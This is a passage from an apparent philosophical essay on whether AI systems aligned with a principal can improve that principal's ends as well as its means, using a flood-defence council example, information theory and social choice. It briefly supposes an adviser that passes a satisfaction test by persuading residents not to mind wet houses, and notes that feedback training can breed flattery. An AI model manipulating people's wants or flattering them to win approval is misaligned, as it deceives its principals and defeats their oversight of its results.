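People's attitudes to policy are weak evidence about their ends. Someone might come to support a tax because she learns it will pay for hospitals, which she has always wanted, or because she has started to care about patients. The last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments is more informative because it involved real money. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system, to a professional fundraiser, or to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

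The researchers had told the system to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Many of the donors probably cared about children already and learned that a small gift could help them. If so, the system improved their means, though the result could look like an improvement in their ends. About four and a half months later, the system had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving. A person who had come to care more about distant children might have given more the second time as well, though she might also have felt that she had done her share.

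*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues that dealt more directly with ends. Students, and then a national online sample, spent four days on exercises about their careers. Some did the exercises by talking to a GPT-4o agent and others by writing in a journal. Those who talked to the agent ended the programme less committed to their career plans.

For many people a career is partly an end, so the agent may have weakened their attachment to something they wanted for its own sake. That might be good for a student who was training as a lawyer only because her father was one, but bad for a student who had good reasons for her plan and lost confidence after a few days of questions. The researchers cannot distinguish these cases by measuring commitment. They could ask both students in ten years whether they are glad they had doubts, but by then the doubts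 might have changed what the students value.

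## Whether the claim is trivial or substantive on each reading

Whether the conservation claim is trivial or substantive depends on what an aligned system ought to serve. For example, a student who was certain about law school may have doubts after four days of talking to an AI system. Whether the system has served her well depends on whether it ought to serve the plan she arrived with, what she would want if she knew more about lawyers, or her actual good. If "aligned" means that a system serves the ends its principal has now, the claim is true of ends by definition, and we learn little about AI from it. On other meanings, the claim is false or can't be judged without looking at the facts.

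### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel 2020) lists six things an AI system could align with. The system could do what its principal instructs, what the principal intends, or what the principal's behaviour reveals a preference for. It could also do what the principal would want if informed and rational (one version of idealised preferences), what is objectively in the principal's interest, or what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

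The table below applies the conservation claim to each target. For ends, the claim is that a system aligned with the council cannot act for better ends than the council now has. For means, the claim is that the system cannot act on a better plan than the council would have found. "True by definition" means the target itself rules out the improvement. "False" means the target allows it, so one good adviser would be a counterexample.

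| Target | Ends | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | True by definition: the system takes its goal from the order | Depends on facts: an order may fix the plan or leave it open |
| Intentions | True by definition: the system acts for what the council has in mind | False: the council can intend dry houses without knowing how to keep them dry |
| Revealed preferences | True by definition: the council's own choices set the goal | Depends on facts: the system must be able to tell a mistake from a preference |
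| Idealised preferences | Depends on facts: the council might or might not want something better after reflection | False: the target includes correcting errors of fact and reasoning |
| Interest or well-being | False: what is good for the town may differ from what the council wants | False: the council may not know how to get what is good for the town |
| Values | Depends on facts: the moral beliefs that define the target may or may not be the council's | False: people with sound moral beliefs can be bad at engineering |

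An adviser has plenty of room to improve on the council's engineering if the order is to keep the new houses dry, but none if the order is to build 200 houses behind the existing levee. A system that follows orders too literally can also do worse than its principal would have done alone. Gabriel's example is King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that.

Revealed preferences bring back the problem of inferring what the council wants from what it does, because people's preferences depend on how they currently understand their options, as *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) notes. A system that read the council's decision as a simple preference for the existing levee would preserve the council's overconfidence. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) makes a similar criticism of systems that learn only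 from observed preferences. Suppose a councillor prefers the ridge to the raised levee, the raised levee to the existing one, and the existing one to the ridge. To treat this as a mistake, the system needs a rule that preferences should not be circular, and it cannot learn that rule from the councillor's behaviour.

The broad reading is plausible here, more so than for most of the other targets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports that developers rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. Gabriel also points out that people's preferences can adapt to bad circumstances. If villagers whose families have lived with floods for generations ask only for sandbags, a system aligned with their revealed preferences will bring sandbags.

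Developers choose between these targets partly by choosing a training method. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), inferring a reward function from people's behaviour would usually count as aiming at revealed preferences, while methods that try to remove cognitive biases could count as aiming at informed preferences. The same record of the council's decisions could therefore produce a system that reproduces the council's confidence in the levee or one that corrects it.

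The last row depends on whose values define the target. If they are the council's own moral beliefs, the system might still behave better than the council does, since people often do things they believe are wrong, but it could not go beyond those beliefs. If they are the beliefs of the whole country, the system could protect the villages against the council's wishes, but it would inherit the country's moral mistakes. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, because people in the past accepted serious injustices and we may be doing the same.

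### What the tautology leaves open

A system that serves only its principal's present ends does not serve better ones, but this leaves open what the principal will want later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct their preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a system aligned with what they want at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments.

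Suppose that on Monday the council does not care about the villages. On Tuesday a councillor asks the adviser where the extra floodwater would go, and the adviser tells her. By Wednesday the council cares. The adviser served the council's ends on all three days, yet those ends improved. Someone who wants to rule this out has to claim that serving people's present ends prevents a system from helping them to better ones, which is a claim about how people and AI systems behave and could be false.

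Ends can also change for the worse without any breach of alignment in this sense. *Constructive Alignment* points out that testing whether people get what they want cannot distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes their wants. An adviser that failed to keep the houses dry could pass the test by persuading the residents not to mind wet houses.

### Who chooses the idealisation

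If alignment means serving idealised preferences, an AI can serve a better end than the principal's current one and still count as aligned, but someone has to choose the procedure for working out what the principal would want. Gabriel's version adds only information and skill at choosing means (instrumental rationality). Following Hume, he observes that these are compatible with any end. A longer procedure might require the councillors to live in one of the villages for a month.

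The choice of procedure could decide the plan. In the earlier example, the council preferred the ridge to a higher levee once it gave downstream damage a weight above 0.1. If full information alone would bring that weight to 0.05, the idealised council would still choose the levee. If a month in the villages would bring it to 0.3, the idealised council would choose the ridge.

A council that doesn't care about the villagers will probably not choose the month in the villages. If the developers choose it instead, the system may improve the council's ends, but a defender of the conservation claim can say that the wisdom came from the developers. The council can't ask its idealised self to choose either, because it needs a procedure to find out what that self would say. *The Specification Trap* (2025) finds the same regress in proposals to specify preferences about how to settle conflicts between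 values, since those preferences are themselves values and people disagree about them too. *On the limits of idealized values* also questions whether idealisation can give a person a privileged, authoritative standard, partly because of this kind of circularity and partly because the answer may be indeterminate.

The regress leaves the claim uncertain, because people may be wiser about procedures than about outcomes, often having less at stake in them. Most of us think a court should hear both sides, and we would agree to this before knowing which side we were on. A council might promise to consult anyone its plans would flood, just because it wants other towns to make the same promise. The consultations might then change what the council cares about. In that case, an imperfect principal would have chosen a procedure that improved its ends.

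*Position* (2026) leaves the procedure unsettled and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. It calls this "an objectivity of means, not of ends". The floor would correct the council's view of its levee. But the floor would also forbid deception even if idealised humanity approved of it, which treats honesty as more than a means. Above the floor, the proposal defers to people's differing values, so an indifferent council could remain indifferent.

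### Whether wisdom obeys a conservation law

The real theorem that comes nearest to a conservation law for wisdom is the data-processing inequality in information theory. Let *G* be the right ranking of ends, *S* the signal that an AI system receives from its principal, and *A* the system's action. The mutual information *I*(*G*; *S*) measures, in bits, how much knowing *S* reduces one's uncertainty about *G*. If the system learns about *G* only through *S*, then

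*I*(*G*; *A*) ≤ *I*(*G*; *S*).

The proof is short. We can write the information that *S* and *A* together carry about *G* in two ways:

*I*(*G*; *S*) + *I*(*G*; *A* | *S*) = *I*(*G*; *A*) + *I*(*G*; *S* | *A*).

The second term is zero, because once we know the signal, the action adds no information about the right ranking. The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*G*; *A*) can't exceed *I*(*G*; *S*).

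Suppose there are four possible rankings of ends, all equally likely, so that identifying the right one takes 2 bits. The principal names the right one half the time and otherwise picks each wrong one equally often. After hearing the answer, the system still has an uncertainty of

½ log₂ 2 + 3 × ⅙ log₂ 6 ≈ 1.79 bits.

The answer therefore carries only about 0.21 bits of information. However intelligent the system is, it can do no better than accept the principal's choice, and it will be right half the time.

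Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to human feedback. In Cao's model, a person compresses her values into judgments and then expresses those judgments as signals, such as ratings. The signals cannot carry more information about her values than either step preserves. Cao then uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that gives the minimum error rate for a given amount of information. With the four rankings, the minimum is 1 − (0.21 + 1)/2, or about 40 per cent, and the actual error rate is 50 per cent. With 1,024 equally likely rankings and the same 0.21 bits, the minimum would be about 88 per cent.

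Cao concludes that collecting more ratings cannot get a system past this limit while people's capacity and the complexity of their values stay the same. Training harder may only teach the system quirks of the feedback, which would fit what we know about flattery. But Cao's target is what people truly want, so the result concerns wisdom they have but fail to convey. If somebody truly wanted to flood the villages and could say so clearly, a system could learn that end without error.

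Processing can lose information, so the data-processing inequality is also not a conservation law. Like Pigden's point that logic is conservative, it limits what one can get out of a given input but not which inputs one may use.

### A second source and a right answer

An AI system usually has other inputs. If it also learns from a source *T*, such as the villagers or a library of moral philosophy, the limit rises to *I*(*G*; *S*, *T*).

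Suppose the second source is as reliable as the principal and makes its mistakes independently. Together the two carry about 0.39 bits of information. The system's best guess is still right only half the time, but its reliability now depends on whether the sources agree. They agree a third of the time, and are then right with probability 0.75. When they disagree, each is right with probability 0.375. The system could therefore act when they agree and choose something reversible when they don't. With a third source of the same kind, its best guess would be right about 58 per cent of the time.

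Somebody still has to decide which sources to trust. If developers choose the source that agrees with the principal most often, they will prefer one that repeats the principal's answers, and so adds no information, to an infallible one, which would agree with this principal only half the time. So a system that could learn better ends from elsewhere may not do so in practice, because its developers reject whatever disagrees with its principal.

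The example also assumes that a right ranking exists. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) expresses scepticism about the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI could help it discover. Laukkonen and colleagues also do not assume that one could extrapolate human flourishing to a coherent endpoint. If there is no right ranking, there is no *G* for the signal to carry information about, and the inequality supports neither side.

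If the right ranking is whatever the principal would want after reflection, it does exist, as a fact about her. But then *S* should include everything the system can observe about her, not just what she says she wants. Her letters and regrets might provide much more than 0.21 bits of information about that ranking.

### What computation can add

The inequality doesn't account for how hard information is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In the standard theory, the messages carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are nearly useless to anyone else.

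Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to the predictive models an observer can use. The usable information in some data is how much seeing the data improves the observer's best available prediction. Decrypting a message can raise its usable information from almost nothing to a lot, even though the standard measure of information stays the same.

For example, suppose the council's levee has two drains, each blocked with probability one half, independently of the other. The levee is in danger if exactly one drain is blocked, because the pressure then builds unevenly. Two inspection reports, one for each drain, together settle whether the levee is in danger, and so carry one bit about it. But a councillor who can only consider one report at a time learns nothing about the danger, since its chance is one half whether or not that drain is blocked. An adviser that compared the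 reports and announced "danger" or "no danger" would give her the whole bit without making any new observation.

Xu and colleagues say that computation can create usable information, in violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) instead describes processing as making existing information more usable, which doesn't violate the inequality. The disagreement seems mostly verbal, because the inequality still holds for the standard measure of information, and both accounts allow processing to improve a prediction.

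*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more striking example: AlphaZero, a game-playing program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its strategies were in some sense already implicit in the rules, but nobody could have used them in that form.

Computation doesn't always produce something worth learning. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 applications of a simple rule. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, the results looked random and the models made no progress. A third rule produced structure that the models kept learning as training continued. Some strategic problems may be like the second rule, and an adviser would be little help with those.

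Still, these results are strong evidence against treating the broad reading as a law. Even an adviser that knew only what was in the council's own files could find a better plan in them.

The same is true of ends that follow from what a council already accepts, such as its complaint against the town upriver. But AlphaZero could improve by itself because the rules of chess determine who has won. A system thinking about ends has no such result to learn from unless somebody supplies a standard, and it will not discover which standard is right through more computation.

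### When the principal is many people

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator. A council has several members, which is a problem even for the tautology about present ends. Suppose three councillors rank the plans as follows.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ridge | Raised levee | Existing levee |
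| B | Raised levee | Existing levee | Ridge |
| C | Existing levee | Ridge | Raised levee |

Two of the three council members prefer the ridge to the raised levee, two prefer the raised levee to the existing one, and two prefer the existing one to the ridge. The council therefore has the circular preferences that looked like a mistake in one person, although none of its members has made a mistake. If it votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the plan the chair saves for last will win.

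*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that individual preferences do not automatically add up to a coherent collective will. Gabriel cites Kenneth Arrow and others, who proved that every rule for consistently combining individual rankings violates some very mild conditions. Until somebody chooses a rule, the council may have no present end for an aligned system to conserve. An adviser could at least tell the councillors that the order of the votes will decide the outcome, which they may not have realised.

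Gabriel suggests several ways to find principles that people with different values could accept. They might look for principles they already share for different reasons, such as human rights, or vote after public discussion. They might also ask which principles they would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a device the philosopher John Rawls called the "veil of ignorance". A councillor who did not know whether she would live in the town or downstream would have good reason to prefer the ridge. But each method brings in people or considerations that a council could leave out if it were the only principal.

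Groups can also do badly when their members' ends are good. Suppose ten towns along a river care equally about everyone who lives on it. Each can flood one of its own fields to store water, at a cost of 10. If all ten do this, they avoid 200 in damage between them. If one refuses, the others lose their fields for nothing. A town should therefore flood its field only if it thinks there is more than a 5 per cent chance that the other nine will flood theirs. Suppose every town thinks each of the others has an independent 70 per cent chance of cooperating. The chance that all nine will is then about 4 per cent, so every town keeps its field dry, and together they miss a net gain of 100.

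These towns already have ends as good as one could ask, so better ends would not help them. They lack a reason to trust one another. An adviser could collect a promise from each town to flood its field if all the others made the same promise. Unlike the two governments in a standoff, the towns have no opposed aims to settle first.

A civilisation might therefore be reckless even though most people in it are sensible, and AI systems aligned with those people could make it less reckless by helping them agree. This would be an improvement in means. How reassuring this is depends on whether our worst problems are more like the ten towns or the council and the villages.

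### "Cannot" and "does not by default"

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an aligned system *cannot* add wisdom. The trials already provide some for wisdom about means. For example, people became less confident of a conspiracy theory after an AI system gave them better evidence. For wisdom about ends, the claim is safe from counterexamples only when the definition of "aligned" guarantees it.

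A claim about what happens *by default* is harder to refute but more informative about the world. The most defensible version is probably that AI systems trained and selected for their principals' approval will improve judgment about means much more than judgment about ends, unless somebody deliberately arranges otherwise.

We have several reasons to expect this. People can correct a bad forecast by seeing what happens, but they have no comparable way to correct a bad end. Developers who reward agreement will tend to remove sources that would have challenged the principal. If Wei Dai is right, training a system to be loyal may also make it worse at philosophy. But language models learn from a very wide range of moral argument, and people ask them what to do. Some of those people may adopt better ends as a result, even though nobody planned it.

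The phrase "by default" needs a fixed meaning, or a defender of the claim could call every counterexample a deliberate arrangement. The phrase could refer to systems that companies offer to the general public without special instructions to question people's aims.

A trial could then test the claim. Researchers could give such a system to a randomly chosen half of a large group of councils for a year, then withdraw it. To measure wisdom about means, they could compare how accurate the councils' forecasts were and how well their plans achieved their stated goals. To measure wisdom about ends, they could let each council pay to spare its neighbours some damage and record how much it paid, having described the damage plainly so that ignorance could not explain the choice. People from towns and villages would have to agree beforehand on what would count as an improvement. Researchers should also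 present the councillors with the best case against any new view they had adopted and check whether they still held it.

The default claim would be false if the advised councils, compared with the others, improved about as much in their ends as in their means, or improved in neither. The researchers should measure ends again some months after withdrawing the adviser, because any improvement might fade, as the AI system's effect on charitable giving did.
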